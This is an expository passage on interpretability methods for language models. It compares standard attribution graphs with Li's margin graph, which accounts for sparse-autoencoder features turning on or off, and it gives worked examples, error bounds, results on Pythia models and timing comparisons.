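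In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) call their version an attribution graph. They studied an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using transcoders instead of autoencoders. The transcoders use JumpReLU and predict the output of feed-forward layers from sparse features. The graph's nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the output scores. An edge's weight is the source feature's activation times the derivative of the target's score with respect to that activation.

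This derivative is taken with the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation layers held fixed at their values for the prompt. The transcoders replace the feed-forward layers, so no other nonlinearity lies between two features, and the edges into a feature add up exactly to its score. But the graph does not show why attention moved information from one word to another. For example, when a model completes "Aunt" with "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, the graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but not to the "Aunt" before it.

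Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by ablating features in the original model. The graph's influence scores between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. One layer after a perturbation, the effects were reasonably similar in the original model and its linearised version, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that their graphs leave out inactive features, which can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people suppress a group of "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model invents an answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" features are off, which a graph of active features cannot show. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin". They suggest also searching for features that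 are "one ablation away" from being active. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* likewise computes effects only from nonzero transcoder features.

### The margin graph

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, predicts which inactive features an intervention would turn on. Li uses pairs of autoencoders at neighbouring layers, with one transformer block (an attention layer and a feed-forward layer) between them. The intervention multiplies the coefficient u of one feature at the earlier layer by a factor α, where α = 0 removes the feature. To first order, the scores at the next layer change by

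(α − 1) · u · E J d

where d is the feature's direction, J is the block's matrix of derivatives before the intervention, and E is the next autoencoder's encoder matrix. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, Li differentiates through the attention weights and the normalisation at the position of the intervention, so the errors below do not come from freezing them.

The standard graph (Li's term) adds the predicted changes only to the scores of features that were already on. The margin graph adds them to every feature's score and then reapplies the selection rule. A feature's margin is how far its score would have to move, with all other scores fixed, to turn the feature on or off. The margin is positive for features that are on and negative for the rest.

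Suppose the next layer's autoencoder has three features and K = 1, and a researcher removes a feature at the earlier layer.

| Feature | Score before | Margin | Predicted change | Score after | Coefficient before | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.5 | +0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

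B turns on even though its score falls, because A's score falls further. C's score rises the most, but C stays off. If the predicted scores are exact, so are the margin graph's coefficients. The standard graph predicts neither switch. Its error has length 2.27 and the true change in the coefficients has length 2.62, so its relative error is 0.86. Predicting no change would give a relative error of 1.

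The two graphs can agree when the intervention is milder. Lowering the earlier feature's coefficient by 10% changes the scores to 1.95, 1.79 and 0.56, so A stays on and both graphs predict A's coefficient correctly. The switch occurs when the earlier feature's coefficient has fallen by half, where A and B tie at 1.75.

### Why the margin graph is exact for an affine block

Li proves that the margin graph makes no errors if no scores tie and the block is affine along the intervention, meaning that the same linear formula plus a constant gives its output all the way from the original activation to the changed one.

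1. If the intervention adds v to the block's input, the block's output changes by exactly Jv.
2. The encoder's scores are a linear function of that output plus a constant, so they change by exactly EJv, which is the predicted change.
3. Applying the selection rule to the correct scores gives the correct coefficients, including those of features that turn on or off.

In a ReLU network, the first step holds if the intervention leaves every unit in the block on the same side of its kink and nothing else in the block is curved. Real transformer blocks are curved, and this curvature is the only remaining source of error in the margin graph.

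The standard graph can be wrong even for an affine block. It predicts zero for every feature that turns on, so its relative error is at least the square root of those features' share of the squared change in the coefficients. In the example, B's share is 42%, so the error is at least 0.65.

Li also bounds the error in each score for a curved block. The bound grows with the square of the intervention's length and with how fast J changes. If a feature's predicted margin is larger than the bound on its own score plus the largest bound on the other side of the cutoff, its predicted state must be right. One cannot measure exactly how fast J changes along the whole intervention, so Li estimated it from three points. In a test on single-feature interventions, 59% to 87% of the predicted states passed this check, and none of the 668 million that passed was wrong. Most of these were easy cases, since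 nearly all features are off before and after the intervention. Among features predicted to be on, only 32% to 57% passed.

### How often features switch

Li tested five public pairs of TopK autoencoders and one ReLU pair on Pythia models with 70 or 160 million parameters. The TopK autoencoders keep 16 or 32 of their 32,768 features, so some feature is usually just below the cutoff. Li removed each active feature, one at a time, at 512 positions in ordinary text. The third column gives the share of the squared change in coefficients that came from features turning on or off, averaged over the removals that switched at least one feature. The last two columns give median relative errors.

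| Autoencoders and layers | Removals that switch a feature | Share of the change | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia-70M, 3 to 4 | 84% | 77% | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| TopK, Pythia-70M, 1 to 2 | 74% | 84% | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| TopK, Pythia-70M, 4 to 5 | 89% | 75% | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| TopK, Pythia-160M, 6 to 7 | 89% | 73% | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| TopK, Pythia-70M-deduped, 3 to 4 | 88% | 80% | 0.794 | 0.128 |
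| ReLU, Pythia-70M-deduped, 3 to 4 | 69% | 5% | 0.075 | 0.022 |

Features switch almost as often in the ReLU pair as in the TopK pairs, but the switching features contribute only 5% of the change because their coefficients start from zero. The standard graph is therefore already fairly accurate for the ReLU pair. This pair also differs from the TopK pair on the same model in training data and software, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but the difference in contribution is what the two activation rules imply. Li also defines margins for JumpReLU but did not test any JumpReLU autoencoders, so it is unknown how much the method would improve graphs like those of Ameisen and colleagues.

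Milder interventions switch fewer features. When Li lowered a coefficient by 10%, the selection changed in 19% to 25% of cases on the public TopK pairs. Under this intervention, the errors on the main pair (the first in the table) were 0.017 for the standard graph and 0.010 for the margin graph.

Most of the improvement comes from recomputing the cutoff. Li tried a version that updates every score but compares it with the old cutoff. In the three-feature example, this version would turn every feature off, because no updated score reaches the old cutoff of 2.0. Its median error, averaged over mild and strong interventions on the main pair, was 0.516, close to the standard graph's 0.564 and far above the margin graph's 0.033.

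Identifying the features that turn on takes both the margin and the predicted change. Li tested three methods on the main pair, giving each the true number of such features. Ranking features by their predicted scores, as the margin graph does, was right 85% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the features closest to the cutoff and 2.6% for choosing those with the largest predicted increase.

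A more accurate gradient estimate improves the standard graph only slightly. Recomputing the attention softmax exactly, as Kramár and colleagues do, lowered the graph's error on the main pair from 0.739 to 0.731. Combining this recomputation with a new selection gave an error of 0.072.

Removing many features at once makes the intervention larger and the effect of curvature stronger. When Li removed all 16 active features on the main pair, the margin graph's error rose to 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. Averaging the derivatives at five points along the intervention before selecting again reduced the margin graph's error to 0.124.

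### Better coefficients, worse predictions of the output

Li tested whether more accurate coefficients give more accurate predictions of the model's behaviour. The test used the main pair and prompts in which the next word should be a verb that agrees with its subject. The output measure was the score of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. Li inserted each graph's predicted coefficients into the model, ran the remaining layers, and compared the resulting change in this measure with the change that the actual intervention caused.

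| Coefficients inserted at the next layer | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph, with random features turned on | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact coefficients | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph's error is almost twice the standard graph's and larger than the error from predicting no change. Even the exact coefficients do badly, so most of the problem must come from how Li inserts them. The procedure updates the reconstruction but keeps the old error term, even though the true error term also changes when features switch.

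In the three-feature example, suppose the scores of A, B and C are the activation's three entries. With K = 1, the autoencoder reconstructs only the largest entry, and the other two make up the error term. Before the intervention, the reconstruction is (2.0, 0, 0) and the error term is (0, 1.8, 0.5).

| Activation | A | B | C | Distance from the true result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
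| Standard graph's coefficients, old error term | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Exact coefficients, old error term | 0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.42 |
| True result | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0 |

With the exact coefficients, B appears twice, once in the reconstruction and once in the old error term. A disappears, although the true activation still contains 1.5 of it. The standard graph avoids both problems because it never moves a feature between the reconstruction and the error term.

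Li measured the same imbalance in the real autoencoders. On the public TopK pairs, the features that turned on or off changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the whole activation changed, and the error term cancelled the excess. The ratio was 0.045 on the ReLU pair.

A feature can also turn on in the autoencoder without the model starting to represent anything new. In the example, B's coefficient rises from 0 to 1.7 even though the amount of B in the activation falls from 1.8 to 1.7.

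The output test covers only one pair of autoencoders and one task. Li dropped a planned second task, on repeating patterns, because the model could not do it reliably. Still, the explanation applies wherever someone inserts TopK coefficients and keeps the old error term. To predict what happens later in the model, it is better to pass on the predicted activation change, Jv, which includes the change in the error term. When Li tried this across two blocks, predicting the third layer's coefficients from the first layer's activation change gave a median error of 0.053. Converting the change into coefficients at the middle layer and back gave 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph.

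Tracing circuits through the model's own neurons avoids both the error term and the cutoff. Marks and colleagues found neurons much less suitable than autoencoder features, since it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the model's performance on verb agreement. However, they used the outputs of the feed-forward layers as neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, Arora and colleagues instead used the values just after the activation function and got circuits about 100 times smaller than with the outputs.

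### Comparing graphs from two training runs

Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting weights learn different features, so their graphs differ even for the same text. To find out how much of a graph carries over, Li trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M from six random seeds and tried to rebuild each run's graph from another's.

The method writes each feature direction of run A as a combination of a few directions from run B, and does the same for the encoder. In matrix form, D_A = D_B M and E_A = N E_B, where D holds the directions. If these equations hold exactly, the full graphs are related by

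E_A J D_A = N (E_B J D_B) M

so B's graph determines A's. In practice the fit is only approximate. Li scored the result by the share of the graph's squared weights it reproduced.

| What Li rebuilt, and from what | Score |
|---|---|
| A's whole graph, pairing each feature with at most one of B's | 0.22 |
| A's whole graph, combining several of B's features | 0.57 |
| A's graph for its active features, from all of B's features | 0.85 |
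| A's graph for its active features, from B's active features only | 0.47 |

Pairing features one to one works poorly because most features have no single counterpart. At the earlier layer, only 20% of the directions closely matched a single direction in the other run.

The drop from 0.85 to 0.47 comes from leaving out B's inactive features. Adding back the tenth of them nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. Features that are on in one run are therefore often combinations of features in the other run, some of which narrowly miss its cutoff. An edge that appears in only one of two graphs may be missing from the other for this reason, rather than because the graphs describe the model differently. It is worth checking the features just below the cutoff in each graph before concluding that the two conflict.

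Part of the difference may also come from short training. Li trained these autoencoders on 200 million activations, while most of the public ones were trained on 8.2 billion tokens. The share of features that matched between seeds was still rising when Li stopped training.

### When to rerun the model

Li advises anyone who needs only the changed coefficients to rerun the block between the two layers, which gives them exactly. Rerunning was also faster than the margin graph on an A100 graphics processor, taking 2.9 milliseconds against 10.3 for 48 interventions at one position. It was still faster at 768 interventions, the largest number tested. On a laptop-class Apple M4, the margin graph first became faster at 192 interventions, taking 41 milliseconds against 58 for rerunning.

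The margin graph needs one derivative calculation per active feature at the earlier layer, and each calculation takes roughly as much work as running the block. The graph can save time only if the results are reused, for example to predict the effects of many different changes to the same features. Timings might differ in larger models, but removing each feature once leaves nothing to reuse.

For removing many features together, Li recommends averaging derivatives along the intervention and selecting again. Judging by Li's timings, rerunning is the better choice here too, because averaging needs several derivative calculations for each intervention and was slower at every number tested, on both machines. To learn how an intervention affects the output, one should run the rest of the model as well.

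The graph is still useful because it shows which connections produce a feature's score and which inactive features are close to turning on, while a rerun gives only the result. Using it this way means keeping the predicted scores of all features at the next layer, including inactive ones, and applying the selection rule again.
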